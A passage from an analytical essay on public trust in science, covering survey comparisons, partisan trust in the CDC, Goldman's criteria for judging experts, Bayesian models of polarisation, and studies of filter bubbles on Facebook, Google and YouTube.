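Herrick and colleagues wrote that 63% of people in Britain trusted science a lot in 2020 and that 34% do now. The magazine feature *The surprising truth about trust in science* repeated the comparison.

The two numbers come from different surveys. The 63% is from Wellcome's 2020 survey, in which Gallup telephoned about 1,000 people, including some in Northern Ireland. The 34% is from More in Common's November 2025 poll of 4,050 people, which excluded Northern Ireland. More in Common usually polls online.

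Wellcome's 2025 survey offers a fairer comparison because it continues the series that produced the 63%. It found that 51% of people in the UK trusted science a lot, a fall of 12 percentage points instead of 29. With samples of about 1,000, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 or 5 points, so the fall was real. But it started from an unusual peak, and Northern Europe as a whole is back near its 2018 level.

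The other 17 points are the gap between two surveys from the same year, so they can't be a change over time. In Wellcome's survey, 51% trusted science a lot and 34% trusted it some, a total of 85%. More in Common's total was 84%, so the surveys differ mainly in how many people chose the strongest answer. A switch from telephone to online interviewing would be expected to produce this difference, since people tend to give warmer answers to a live interviewer than to a screen. People who agree to a long call from a stranger may also be more trusting than people who join an online panel. Nobody has run both methods side by side on this question in Britain, so the exact share due to interviewing is unknown, but the method and the sample together account for more than half of the reported fall.

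People's own accounts fit the smaller figure. Only 9% of Britons told More in Common that they trusted science and scientists less than they had a few years earlier. If strong trust had fallen by 29 points, at least 29% of people would have moved down a level, and most of them would have had to forget that their trust had dropped.

Another British measure has fallen, and it has no obvious flaw of this kind. *Battle for Reality* (Highfield, 2026) reports that in the Public Attitudes to Science survey, which has run for 25 years, the share of people who think the scientific information they hear is "generally true" fell from 50% in 2019 to 40% in 2025. But the question covers headlines, adverts and posts as well as what scientists publish. A person who sees more rubbish about science than before, and recognises it as rubbish, should answer it more cautiously even if their trust in scientists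 hasn't changed. In the 2025 survey, 82% of people said that scientists make a valuable contribution to society, according to *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

### Trust in agencies

Trust in government agencies has changed much faster than trust in scientists, and in the United States it has moved in opposite directions among supporters of the two parties. The clearest example is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. *Americans’ trust in the CDC has plummeted since 2025, new poll finds* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a survey of about 2,200 adults by Harvard University and the de Beaumont Foundation. Half trusted the CDC's health recommendations in the spring of 2026, down from 77% a year earlier.

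AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 1,036 adults how much they trusted information from federal agencies in general. Its figure includes everyone who trusted the information at least a moderate amount. The table shows both polls beside Pew's question about scientists.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the CDC's recommendations, 2025 to 2026 | 63% to 67% | 92% to 34% |
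| Trust information from federal agencies, 2024 to 2026 | 26% to 49% | 72% to 41% |
| Have confidence in scientists, October 2024 to October 2025 | 66% to 65% | 88% to 90% |

Between the two CDC polls, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary in the Trump administration, dismissed long-serving vaccine experts. Several of the agency's leaders resigned or said that he had forced them out, and the CDC tried to cut the number of vaccines it recommends for children. Between AP-NORC's two polls, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Neither party's supporters changed their view of scientists much, which suggests that people can distinguish scientists from the agencies that employ some of them. At least 80% of the public still trusted doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

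The fall in Democrats' trust may be warranted. Public health experts and medical associations criticised the changes at the CDC, and people who had trusted the agency because of its experts had reason to reconsider when those experts left. Republicans mostly approved of the changes, and many thought the agency deserved more trust afterwards. Both groups were reacting to who ran the agency. Opinion polls can't show which group was right, because that depends on the quality of the agency's advice.

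Personalised feeds are a poor fit as an explanation for these numbers, because nothing about the feeds changed in 2025 that would make Democrats distrust the CDC and Republicans trust federal information. Feeds may well have spread news of the dismissals and made each side angrier or happier about them, but the dismissals came first.

### The timing and geography of the decline

Trust in scientists rose between 2018 and 2020, even though personalised feeds were already normal in rich countries by 2018 and lockdowns were pushing more people online. If feeds wore trust down steadily, it should have fallen. The pandemic may have raised trust so strongly that it hid the effect of feeds for a while, but the later American figures don't look like steady erosion either. Republicans' confidence fell sharply within 20 months, then barely moved for four years while they kept using the same platforms.

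That pattern fits the politics of the pandemic better. Scientists became the public face of lockdowns, masks and vaccine requirements, which the parties fought over. People could have followed that fight through feeds, cable news, talk radio or politicians' speeches, and a trend line can't separate the effects of these channels. Republican doubts also have a long history. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat analysed the General Social Survey from 1974 to 2010 and found that conservatives began the period with the most trust in science and ended it with the least. Most of that decline happened before Facebook existed.

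The regional pattern is more mixed. People in Western and Southern Europe, where nearly everyone is online, trust science more than they did in 2018. Trust has fallen in Sub-Saharan Africa, where the smallest share of people are online. This counts against the idea that heavy use of feeds lowers trust. Growth in use may matter more than its level, and use has grown quickly in Africa, but that doesn't easily explain why trust also fell in Eastern Asia and Australia, where use was already heavy in 2018. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare changes in trust with changes in feed use in each country, while allowing for everything else that changed between 2018 and 2025.

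### Hardship, politics and values

People's answers in Wellcome's survey vary more clearly with their finances than with anything to do with media. Across the 140 countries, 39% of those living comfortably trust science a lot, compared with 20% of those who struggle financially. Among people with a lot of confidence in their country's hospitals and clinics, 43% trust science a lot. While 81% of people think scientists' work benefits people like them, only 36% think it benefits most people in their country.

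Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation told Gavi that the loss of trust is not a problem of communication or education. In her account, people believe that science works but doubt that it works for them. She pointed to shortages of the tuberculosis vaccine, and to Kenyans who faced an online registration system and short supplies when they tried to get vaccinated against COVID-19.

Hardship is a good explanation of who distrusts science, but it is less clear that it explains why trust fell. Strong trust is 19 points lower among people who are struggling than among those who are comfortable, so if 10 people in every 100 moved from comfort to hardship and adopted their new group's views, strong trust would fall by only about 2 points. Hardship could explain a bigger fall only if it had started to matter more. There is some sign of this, since trust has fallen fastest among people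 who are financially insecure. The link between trust in science and confidence in health care is also hard to interpret, because some people rate every institution highly. Philippa Michael of Wellcome said that the survey shows where trust has fallen but doesn't explain why.

Politics matters most to trust in scientists in rich Western countries, where conservatives tend to trust them less. ScienceBlog notes that this pattern doesn't hold worldwide, and that local political leaders may be the reason. In Britain, the Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science studied the role of values through the YouGov survey of 4,262 adults in May 2026. Duffy, Cohen and Morini (2026), in *Trust in scientists*, conclude that trust depends less on whether people think scientists are expert than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". Times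 Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* reports that 32% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Reform UK feel scientists are on their side, compared with 50% of Conservatives, 60% of Labour supporters and 71% of Greens. The political divide is widest over climate researchers, according to King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026).

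People with low trust are also more likely to believe that scientists have a political agenda. Forty percent of them agreed that scientists care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress, compared with 10% of people with high trust. The suspicion has some basis in a difference in values between scientists and conservatives. When More in Common polled 142 people working in science, 65% fell into the two most left-leaning of the seven groups it sorts the public into. The sample was small and unweighted, and left-wing views don't make a scientist's results wrong.

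Even so, strong distrust is rare. In the King's sample, 5% rated their trust in scientists at three out of ten or lower. The researchers sorted people into five groups, and Sense about Science's *TrustMapper* lists 872 of the 4,262 respondents, about a fifth, as "Science Critics". Most of them must therefore have rated their trust above three.

These surveys asked each person only once, so the feeling that scientists are not on one's side may be a result of distrust as well as a cause. Feeds could also contribute to that feeling, for example if a Reform voter's feed regularly shows scientists at political marches and rarely in a laboratory. Values and feeds are therefore rival explanations only if feeds don't affect how people see scientists' values.

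### Social media use and trust in science

The most direct survey evidence compares people who use social media for news with people who don't. Brigitte Huber and colleagues found in a 2019 study of 20 countries that people who got more of their news from social media trusted science more on average, though the strength of the link varied with national culture. Social media may not be the cause, since people who like science may follow science accounts. The result is still the opposite of what the argument about feeds implies. The study predates the pandemic and the spread of short-video feeds, so the relationship may have changed.

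More in Common's newer research gives a more mixed picture. Two groups with low trust in science learn about it online. "Sceptical Scrollers", a young, urban tenth of the population, prefer influencers to mainstream media, and 30% of them trust science not much or not at all. "Dissenting Disruptors", a fifth of the population, are more likely than average to hear about science on social media and podcasts, and 16% of them have little or no trust in science. But the two groups most likely to come across science on social media, "Progressive Activists" and the "Incrementalist Left", trust science far more, and half of Progressive Activists trust it a lot.

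Social media use alone therefore doesn't distinguish people who trust scientists from those who don't, though what people see there and whom they believe might. The Sceptical Scrollers are poor evidence that scrolling does harm, because More in Common defined the group partly by its loss of faith in institutions and its search for other sources online. Their distrust of science largely follows from that definition. These figures also don't measure personalisation, since "social media" includes posts from friends and channels that people chose to follow.

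The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a British lobby group, asked people whom they would trust to talk about government investment in research. In its *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), 74% chose researchers and only 28% chose commentators on social media.

People can trust scientists without acting on what they say. In More in Common's research, "Established Liberals" trust science more than any other group, but some still had doubts about the COVID-19 vaccines because companies had developed them so quickly. The political scientist Ben Seyd, reviewing research on public trust, finds that trust is polarised in certain countries but not more widely. He thinks the problem, if there is one, is that scientists' messages have limited influence, and that public distrust of scientists is not the cause.

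## How people who trust different sources come to disagree

Two people can both trust scientists and still disagree, because they trust different scientists. Hardwig thought that when the best experts disagree, a layperson has no good method for choosing between them. Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that laypeople have several methods, though any of them can mislead.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

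Goldman imagined a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and knows too little about the subject to tell who is right. A juror is in a similar position when two eyewitnesses disagree, but can still find out whether each was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looked for equivalent checks on experts and listed five kinds of evidence: credentials, agreement from other experts, interests and biases, track records, and the arguments the experts give. A feed affects how much of each kind a person can see.

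Goldman treated credentials as a form of agreement, because a university that grants a degree vouches that the graduate has mastered the field's methods and accepted facts. A feed often shows only small signs of these credentials, such as "Dr" in an account name or a white coat in a video, so a dermatologist and a vaccine researcher may look equally qualified to talk about vaccines.

Cardoz, Besse and colleagues (2026), in *Public Trust in Science*, studied how people judge scientists on YouTube, Reddit, X and Bluesky. According to RAND Europe's summary of the project, *Examining public trust in science*, scientists and institutions tend to emphasise their expertise, while people who reply often ask who funds them, how independent they are, and whether they have political or commercial links. More credentials will not reassure someone who suspects that a company has paid for a scientist's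 opinion.

The people replying are asking about a kind of evidence that Goldman accepted. If one expert has a reason to lie and the other doesn't, a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the one who doesn't. He cited a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. Part of the gap may exist because companies chose to fund analyses of more promising drugs, but it is large enough to justify some suspicion. But a feed can show the interests of only one side. Journals usually require scientists to declare their funding, so critics can easily find it and post it, while an influencer who sells supplements may declare nothing.

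Counting the experts on each side, rather than judging them one by one, is useful only if those experts would have noticed if the claim were false. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it. Goldman added that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice would not be justified in siding with the creationists. Scientists often would notice a false claim, since they criticise one another's work. Feeds display the number of likes and reposts, which mostly come from people who wouldn't notice.

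Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. Most people can't predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can check. An astronomer who keeps getting such forecasts right must know something that other people don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work, and to some extent for the people the mechanic trains. On a feed, a forecast and its outcome may appear months apart, and the ranking formulas that Meta and X describe do not reward authors for being right. Opponents can repost an expert's one bad forecast and leave out the good ones. But old posts are easy to search, so a determined reader can check a commentator's record more easily than a newspaper reader could in 2001.

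Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because they can't check its premises or tell how well these support the conclusion. Goldman suggested watching how experts answer each other instead. If one answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. This test requires seeing the whole debate, and a feed may show only one side, or a clip that ends before the reply.

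One objection to the list is that using it well takes expertise. A novice may be unable to tell whether a degree is relevant or whether a reply answers a criticism. Goldman did not claim to have solved the problem, and called the novice's situation "often daunting".

### How the same announcement moves two people apart

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief:

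new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose that Ann and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a vaccine is safe, which is odds of 1 to 1. A health agency then announces that the vaccine is safe. Ben thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the agency would say so if it were true, and a 0.2 chance if it were false. Dividing 0.9 by 0.2 gives 4.5, so his odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

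Ann thinks the agency mostly issues reassurances when it has something to hide, so she puts the chance of the announcement at 0.5 if the vaccine is safe and 0.7 if it isn't. Her odds that the vaccine is safe fall to 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71 to 1, which is a probability of 42%.

| | Ben | Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the announcement if the vaccine is safe | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of the announcement if it isn't | 0.2 | 0.7 |
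| Belief that it is safe, at the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one announcement | 82% | 42% |
| After three independent announcements | 99% | 27% |

Ann and Ben have come to disagree without either becoming a relativist. They applied the same rule to the same evidence, and both think there is a fact about whether the vaccine is safe. They disagree about how honest the agency is, which is also a question of fact. Their dispute is therefore shallower than Fogelin's deep disagreements, since records of how the agency handled past problems could bring their views closer together.

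RAND Europe distinguishes a lack of trust, which may just be a lack of interest, from distrust, the belief that scientists may mislead people or act in bad faith. In the calculation, the two affect beliefs differently. Suppose someone thinks the agency has a 0.9 chance of calling a vaccine safe, whether or not it is. That person stays 50% confident that the vaccine is safe, however often the agency repeats the claim. Ann moves away from the agency's view because she treats its reassurance as a warning.

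Repeating the announcement therefore makes Ann more doubtful, but a different speaker might help. Suppose her own doctor tells her that the vaccine is safe, and she thinks there is a 0.8 chance the doctor would say so if it were true and a 0.2 chance if it weren't. Her belief rises from 27% to 59%, so her doctor's one statement more than outweighs the agency's three announcements. In CaSE's research, some people wanted to hear about science from members of their community or people "more like them".

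The word "independent" in the table matters. Suppose that a second agency copies the first with a chance of 0.8, whether or not the vaccine is safe. The chance that both call it safe is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if it is safe and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it isn't. Dividing the first by the second gives 4.5 again, so Ben should stay at 82%. Goldman used this calculation to prove that the guru's followers add no further evidence. If Ben mistakes copies for independent announcements, he will become far too confident, even though his source is good. A feed that shows him the same statement from twenty accounts makes that mistake easy.

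### Models of polarisation among reasonable people

Psychologists have often cited this kind of divergence as a clear sign of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters were more convinced that it deters crime and opponents were less convinced.

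Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when people who follow Bayes' rule can move apart like this. Their condition is stricter than in the example of Ann and Ben, because the two people must agree about how the evidence is produced and may differ only in their starting beliefs. Both people have to move in the same direction if the evidence depends only on the claim in question, but they can move in opposite directions if it also depends on something else. For example, two spectators see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones in which white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

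In their model of the death penalty experiment, the "something else" is what most experts think. They supposed that a study finds the truth 90% of the time when the expert consensus is right, but that researchers' bias makes the result a coin toss when the consensus is wrong. Two conflicting studies are then a sign that the consensus is wrong. A supporter who believes that most experts disagree with them will therefore take the conflict as evidence for their own view. With the paper's starting figures, this supporter goes from 80% to about 88% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and an opponent who also believes that most experts disagree with them goes from 20% to about 12%.

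Jern and colleagues did not claim that the people in the experiment reasoned this way, only that they couldn't rule it out from the results. They also tried random probabilities in the types of model that allow divergence, and beliefs diverged in only 5% to 12% of cases. The same evidence can drive reasonable people apart, but only under certain assumptions.

Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, fitted a model of this type to real data on how people responded when told that scientists agree about climate change. A small number of American conservatives came to believe less in human-caused climate change, and active distrust of scientists, like Ann's distrust of the agency, accounted for this. The effect may be fragile, since the same researchers, with Ullrich Ecker, did not find it again in a later, larger American study.

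O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) showed in *Scientific Polarization* that a group can split even if everyone wants the truth and sees all the same data. Their example is Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Most doctors think a short course of antibiotics is enough, while some treat "chronic Lyme" with long courses. Both sides treat patients and can read the same articles, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think industry money has biased the majority.

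In the model, groups of 2 to 20 simulated scientists choose between treatment A, which everyone knows works half the time, and treatment B, which works more often, though nobody knows that yet. Each scientist tries whichever treatment looks better and reports the results to everyone. If they all trust one another's reports, the group always ends up agreeing, usually that B is better. O'Connor and Weatherall then made the scientists trust a report less when it came from someone whose beliefs were further from their own:

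trust in the report = 1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *d* is the distance between the two scientists' beliefs, from 0 to 1, *m* sets how quickly mistrust grows with distance, and *p* is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing of it. Suppose Jill is 50% sure B is better, *m* is 2, and Ian reports a result that she had given a 0.75 chance. She would go up to 60% if she were certain the result was real, and down to 20% if she were certain it wasn't. If Ian's belief is 0.3 away from hers, her trust in the report is 0.85, and she moves to 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 20% = 54%. If his belief is 0.5 away or more, her trust is 0.75, no higher than before he spoke, so she stays at 50%, as she would whatever he reported.

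Across all the settings tested, 40% of the simulations ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the wrong answer, and 50% in a lasting split. A split can widen even while both sides move towards the truth. In one example, scientists who start at 0.6 and 0.3 move to 0.88 and 0.45 after one good result, so the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.43 and they trust each other less in the next round. More mistrust generally left more of the group believing the wrong answer.

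The 50% depends on the chosen settings and is not a forecast. O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that treating disagreement as a sign of unreliability is justifiable and common, not that it is rational. But the model shows that a divided public is not in itself evidence of filtering. Every simulated scientist saw every result, and the damage came from distrust, as it does in Nguyen's echo chambers.

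In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out a limit on all these explanations. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, people can't rationally expect their own beliefs to drift in a particular direction. Before the agency speaks, Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that it will call the vaccine safe, which would take her to about 42%, and a 40% chance that it won't, which would take her to 62.5%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 50%, where she started. If she knows that her feed will mostly show her posts against the vaccine, she should allow for that in advance. People do polarise predictably, though, and Dorst argues that this can still be rational, but only by giving up some of the standard assumptions.

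### Good reasoning in bad surroundings, or bad reasoning

In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people with false beliefs about topics like vaccines and the climate are mostly reasoning well in a misleading environment. Everyone has to rely on clues about whom to trust, such as what their community believes and who seems competent and well-meaning. Levy calls these clues higher-order evidence, or evidence about how good other evidence is. Where fake experts and hostile politicians supply misleading clues, people arrive at false beliefs by the same method that leads people with better clues to true ones. He would therefore rather improve the environment than urge laypeople to work things out for themselves, which he thinks often leaves them worse informed.

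Another philosopher, Quassim Cassam, places more of the responsibility on the believer. He explains some false beliefs by epistemic vices, which are character traits that get in the way of knowledge, such as closed-mindedness and gullibility. As Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin (2021) explain in *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, he thinks people are open to criticism for their vices because they are responsible for acquiring or keeping them, whereas nobody would criticise a person whose thinking has suffered from childhood lead poisoning. He also distinguishes vices from biases that affect nearly everyone, such as overestimating the risk of whatever was last in the news.

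Meyer and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure such vices. They gave 40 statements, such as "I tend to be too confident in my opinions", to 799 Americans and found two underlying traits: indifference, a lack of interest in finding the truth, and rigidity, a tendency to ignore evidence after making up one's mind. People rate themselves on the questionnaire, so those who are too sure of themselves may not report it. A link between these traits and false beliefs wouldn't refute Levy, since people's surroundings may help to make them rigid.

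Ann's example fits either account, because Bayes' rule does not determine whether 0.5 and 0.7 were reasonable numbers to start from. If she got them from a real scandal at the agency, or from people she had good reason to trust, she is reasoning well and may be unlucky. If she adopted them after the announcement because she wanted to keep believing that the vaccine is harmful, Cassam's criticism is fair. One way to find out is to show her good evidence that the agency has reported safety problems promptly in the past. She will change her numbers if she is reasoning well, but find a new reason to keep them if she is rigid.

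Dutch evidence suggests that such numbers often come from people's offline experiences. Schölvinck, Slief and colleagues (2026), in *Weighing the Evidence*, analysed about 8,500 questionnaires from a representative sample and asked seven focus groups to judge social media posts. They found that whether people believed misinformation on social media was strongly related to their offline experiences. This fits Levy's account better, though a correlation can't show that the experiences came first.

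Similarly, RAND Europe found that when scientists admit uncertainty, some people see them as honest, while others, especially those who are already sceptical, find more reason to doubt them. Ben and Ann could react in these opposite ways to the same admission.

### Telling people how far scientists agree

If people disagree partly because they misjudge what experts think, telling them what experts think should reduce the disagreement. The largest direct test of this idea is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which assigned 10,527 people recruited online to one of three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, a second also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither claim. Beforehand, participants guessed on average that 85% of scientists agreed about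 human-caused climate change.

The table gives the effects of the 97% message in standard deviations, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that human activity is the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The message changed people's estimates of scientific agreement far more than it changed their own views. The evidence was slightly against any effect on support for public action. Adding the 88% figure made no further difference to beliefs, worry or support. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found a similar pattern, with effects of 0.56 on estimates of agreement and about 0.1 on people's own views.

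Beliefs may have moved so little because many participants already accepted climate change. They were recruited through social media, and 68% had a degree. Goldman's argument suggests another reason. Someone who thinks that climate scientists copy one another, or would lose their grants if they dissented, can accept the 97% figure and still count it as a single opinion.

People with less trust in climate scientists, and people on the political right, corrected their estimates more than others did after seeing the message, mainly because their first guesses were further from the truth. Among people who began with the same guess, those on the left tended to move more than those on the right. Distrust therefore seems to have weakened the message's effect without reversing it. But these comparisons concern people's estimates of what scientists think, which Ann could correct without trusting scientists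 at all.

The experiment measured reactions to one message, whereas a feed delivers many, some of which contradict each other. Earlier studies cited by the researchers found that the corrected estimates were still detectable days or weeks later, and that repeating the message helped people who had come across conflicting information in the meantime.

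## How much personalised feeds separate what people see

Ann's and Ben's views moved apart after they heard the same announcement. The usual complaint about personalised feeds, however, is that people like Ann and Ben no longer hear the same announcements. Researchers can test this by recording what different users see, but they can learn less about trust from these records than people often assume.

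### Bubbles and echo chambers

Pariser's term "filter bubble" covers only the narrowing that algorithms cause. Nguyen uses a broader term, "epistemic bubble", for any setting in which relevant voices are missing, whatever the cause. People choose Facebook friends they like, and they tend to like people who resemble them, so someone who gets news from friends may never see a good argument for the other side, even if nobody planned it that way.

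In an echo chamber, people hear other voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen took the idea from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of Fox News and the American talk radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, which gave his listeners a reason to dismiss a newspaper report before they read it. He also explained opposing views in ways that cast doubt on the honesty of anyone who held them.

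Contact with other views can end an epistemic bubble, because people in it lack information and have no reason to reject it. In an echo chamber, the same contact may do nothing or make matters worse. Suppose Ann follows a podcaster who tells her that the health agency is corrupt and will soon call a new vaccine safe. She is 50% sure that he has inside knowledge. She thinks he would have a 95% chance of predicting this correctly if he did, and a 60% chance if he were guessing. When the agency calls the vaccine safe, her confidence that he has inside knowledge rises to 61%, although almost anyone could have predicted the announcement. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this technique evidential pre-emption.

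Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a pizza restaurant housed a child sex trafficking ring. A believer went there with an assault rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where the theory had grown decided he was a paid actor.

Nguyen thinks bubbles easily form by accident, while echo chambers probably exist because somebody gains power from them. An algorithm could therefore produce a bubble on its own, but an echo chamber also needs people who supply reasons for distrust.

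### What records of exposure can measure

Shared epistemic ground consists of shared facts, sources and standards. Two people share a fact if, for example, both believe that researchers tested a particular vaccine in a large trial. They share a source if both would trust the same doctor. They share a standard if both think a large trial is better evidence than a friend's story.

Records of exposure give only partial evidence of whether people share facts and sources, and none of whether they share standards. They can show that Ann and Ben came across the same report or newspaper, but not that both believed it. If the records show little overlap, people have lost one route to shared facts. If they show a lot, people may still lack shared ground, because those in an echo chamber can read the other side's newspapers every day. Nguyen complains that several researchers have dismissed echo chambers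 using data that are evidence only against bubbles. The confusion is common, and a literature review for the Royal Society found that even academics don't always agree on what the terms mean.

Nearly all the data also concern politics rather than science. In the United States, where the parties disagree about climate change and vaccines, the political content people read is a reasonable guide to what they see about those topics, but it is a poor guide to what they see about astronomy.

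### The isolation index

A common measure of how separated audiences are is the isolation index, which researchers had long used to study racial segregation. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) applied it to news in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*. In a simple example with two news sites, conservatives make eight visits to site A and two to site B, while liberals make two visits to A and eight to B.

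1. Find the share of each site's visits that conservatives make. It is 80% for A and 20% for B.
2. Average those shares over the conservatives' visits: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.
3. Do the same for the liberals' visits: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%.
4. Subtract: 68 − 32 = 36 percentage points.

The index is 0 when both groups divide their visits among sites in the same way, and 100 when they never visit the same site. For American news sites in 2009, the average was 60.6% for conservatives and 53.1% for liberals, so the index was 7.5. The average conservative's figure matched that of someone who read only usatoday.com, and the average liberal's matched that of someone who read only cnn.com.

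The index was low partly because a few large, fairly centrist sites drew most of the visits. Readers of extreme sites also read other sites. For example, visitors to rushlimbaugh.com were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited nytimes.com. This fits Nguyen's account if these visitors read the New York Times without trusting it.

The index can miss separation within a site. If conservatives and liberals visit a video site equally often, the site adds nothing to the index, even if each group watches only videos from its own side. If the index were calculated by video instead of by site, it would be 100 for the same visits.

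Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, studied the browsing records of about 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online in the spring of 2013. They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican, and each person by the typical score of the outlets they read. By this measure, two randomly chosen people would typically be 0.11 apart, about the distance between ABC News (0.48) and Fox News (0.59).

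Among opinion articles, the distance was 0.17 for readers who came from social media and 0.13 for those who went straight to a news site. For ordinary reporting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.11. But readers who came from social media also saw a wider range of outlets, because people who go straight to news sites tend to visit only a few. Social media can therefore increase the distance between two people's average reading while showing each of them more from the other side. Flaxman and colleagues could not tell whether ranking, friends or the readers' own clicks caused the difference.

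### Facebook in 2020

To separate those causes, researchers need to know what a feed could have shown, what it did show and what the user clicked. Meta gave outside academics access to such data for the 2020 American election.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's own software to estimate the political leaning of every active adult user in the United States, and of their friends, pages and groups. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. Most of the rest came from sources with no clear leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than one quarter.

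A post counts as "like-minded" based on its source, so a cousin's wedding photos count if the cousin shares the user's politics. News made up only 6.7% of what the median user saw, and political content 6.9%. In a feed of 100 posts, about seven would be news, perhaps three of them from like-minded sources.

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, used aggregated data for 208 million users to compare the political news users could have seen with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with. Audiences were already highly segregated in the news they could have seen, more so in what appeared in their feeds, and most of all in what they engaged with. There was also a substantial body of news that only conservatives consumed, with no equivalent among liberals.

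Ranking controls the step from what users could have seen to what they did see, and the size of that step is disputed. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, points out that the increase in segregation appears when the researchers group links by website and vanishes when they count each story separately. Grouping by website treats all YouTube videos as the same, which is the weakness in the isolation index described above. Messing is a former Facebook researcher who worked on the company's earlier study of the question, so he has some stake in the answer. But González-Bailón and colleagues themselves wrote that grouping by website probably understates segregation.

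Counting by story rather than by website shows that American Facebook users were much more divided in the news they saw, and that the ranking of their feeds contributed less to the division. Messing did find that, after ranking, the division was slightly larger for stories shared by friends and pages and smaller for stories shared in groups.

Facebook's algorithms may still contribute to the segregation in other ways. The posts a user could have seen depend on the user's friends, pages and groups, which Facebook's software also recommends. Neither Messing nor González-Bailón and colleagues could measure how much of the initial segregation came from these recommendations.

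### Google Search and YouTube

Pariser's "Egypt" example was about Google Search. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to save the results shown to volunteers recruited before the 2018 and 2020 American elections. In 2020 the extension captured 227,659 pages of results from 459 people.

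They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the gap on this scale between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the search results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on in the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

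The two groups saw similar search results but made different choices. The small gap in the results came largely from differences in age, other characteristics and the words people typed. Flaxman and colleagues found the widest separation, 0.20, among opinion articles reached through search, but they recorded only clicks, and Robertson's data suggest that readers' choices explain much of that separation. The filter bubble describes recent search results poorly, although people who agree to install tracking software may be unusual, and Google in 2018 may have personalised less than it did when Pariser wrote.

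A video platform is a harder case, because the next video can start without the viewer choosing it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 32 of them centrist and 93 with far-right tastes. Four automated accounts, or bots, watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then carried on with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others watched whatever YouTube recommended, picking from the top of the sidebar, at random from the sidebar, or at random from the homepage. The researchers could then calculate:

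effect of the person's own preferences = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched by following recommendations

If the person's videos averaged 0.10 on a partisan scale and the bot's averaged 0.04, the person's own choices would account for the extra 0.06. This difference was positive for all three kinds of recommendation and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. On average, YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than the videos these people picked. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right videos nearly disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

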